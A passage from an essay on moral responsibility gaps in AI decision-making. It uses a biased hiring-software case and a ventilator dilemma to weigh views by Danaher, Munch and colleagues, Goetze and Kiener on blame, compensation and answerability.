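*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI-assisted bail decisions, cites evidence that people attribute responsibility to AI systems, though less than to humans. Oimann and Tollon think such evidence is a problem for all seven writers, but most of all for those with a response-dependent view, because anyone who believes that reactions constitute responsibility has to consider whether to blame robots. Even if it were right to blame them, April could not get a sincere apology from the hiring software.

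### Could a gap be a good thing?

In 2016, Danaher warned of a "retribution gap", where people want to punish someone when a robot causes harm but there may be nobody who deserves it. Kraaijeveld replied that this desire is a poor guide to who is to blame, and *The risks of autonomous machines* argues that nobody is to blame for some of these harms.

According to *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Danaher later argued that responsibility gaps can even be desirable, because they relieve people of the burden of tragic moral choices. Suppose a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. Whichever patient she chooses, she may feel for the rest of her life that she wronged the other. Letting a machine choose would spare her that feeling.

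Lauritz Munch, Jakob Mainz and Jens Christian Bjerring argue more broadly in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (2023) that we have some reason to welcome responsibility gaps, because it can be bad for people to be responsible for wrongdoing, according to the abstract on PhilArchive. They don't claim that this reason always outweighs the reasons against doing so.

Both arguments protect a user who could not have known or acted otherwise, but neither gives April anyone to hold responsible. They are also more persuasive in the ventilator case than in the hiring case, because the doctor can't save both patients, whereas Herbert's company didn't have to discriminate against anyone. If companies could escape responsibility by automating unpleasant decisions, they might automate them for their own comfort rather than because the decisions were tragic.

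A hospital could spare the doctor the choice by leaving it to a machine, and still have someone explain to the dead patient's family how the choice was made. That person would answer to the family even if nobody was to blame. This would keep much of what Danaher values about the responsibility gap, though the conversation would still be hard for whoever had it.

### Apology without blame

The law already separates compensation from blame. Under strict liability, a farmer may have to pay for damage that her cattle do to a neighbour's land even if she took every precaution. Goetze notes that some writers have proposed a similar rule for AI, but objects that it leaves open how to treat the person who has to pay. An insurer could also send April a cheque without anyone speaking to her. Evidence of proper care matters in Kiener's strict answerability, unlike in strict liability, because it shows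 that the person who answers doesn't deserve blame.

If Herbert is blameless, he cannot sincerely admit to doing wrong, as a person at fault could. He can only acknowledge his part and say he is sorry about what happened. April might reasonably feel that such an apology is not enough, as Baum and colleagues' argument from justice suggests.

Blame is also useful. As Goetze points out, people who are blamed learn that they behaved badly and gain a reason to do better. A company that owed its applicants only answers could hire someone to write sympathetic letters and leave its software unchanged. Having to compensate them would give it a stronger incentive to fix the software, unless paying was cheaper.

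Kiener doubts that people would still need blame once they had a fair and workable system of answering to one another. He accepts, though, that blame can be warranted when someone's answer reveals a fault, so he would allow April to blame the company with the sympathetic letters, which seems to be a counterexample to his view.

On this approach, April can ask for an answer before she knows whether anyone is to blame. Herbert may be able to show that he took reasonable care, or he may admit that he ignored evidence of bias. The company might have to admit that it never asked the developer about bias. If everyone has a good answer, April has nobody to blame, but she will know that they had to account for what they did. If the company then keeps using the software unchanged, it can't give the next applicant the same answer.
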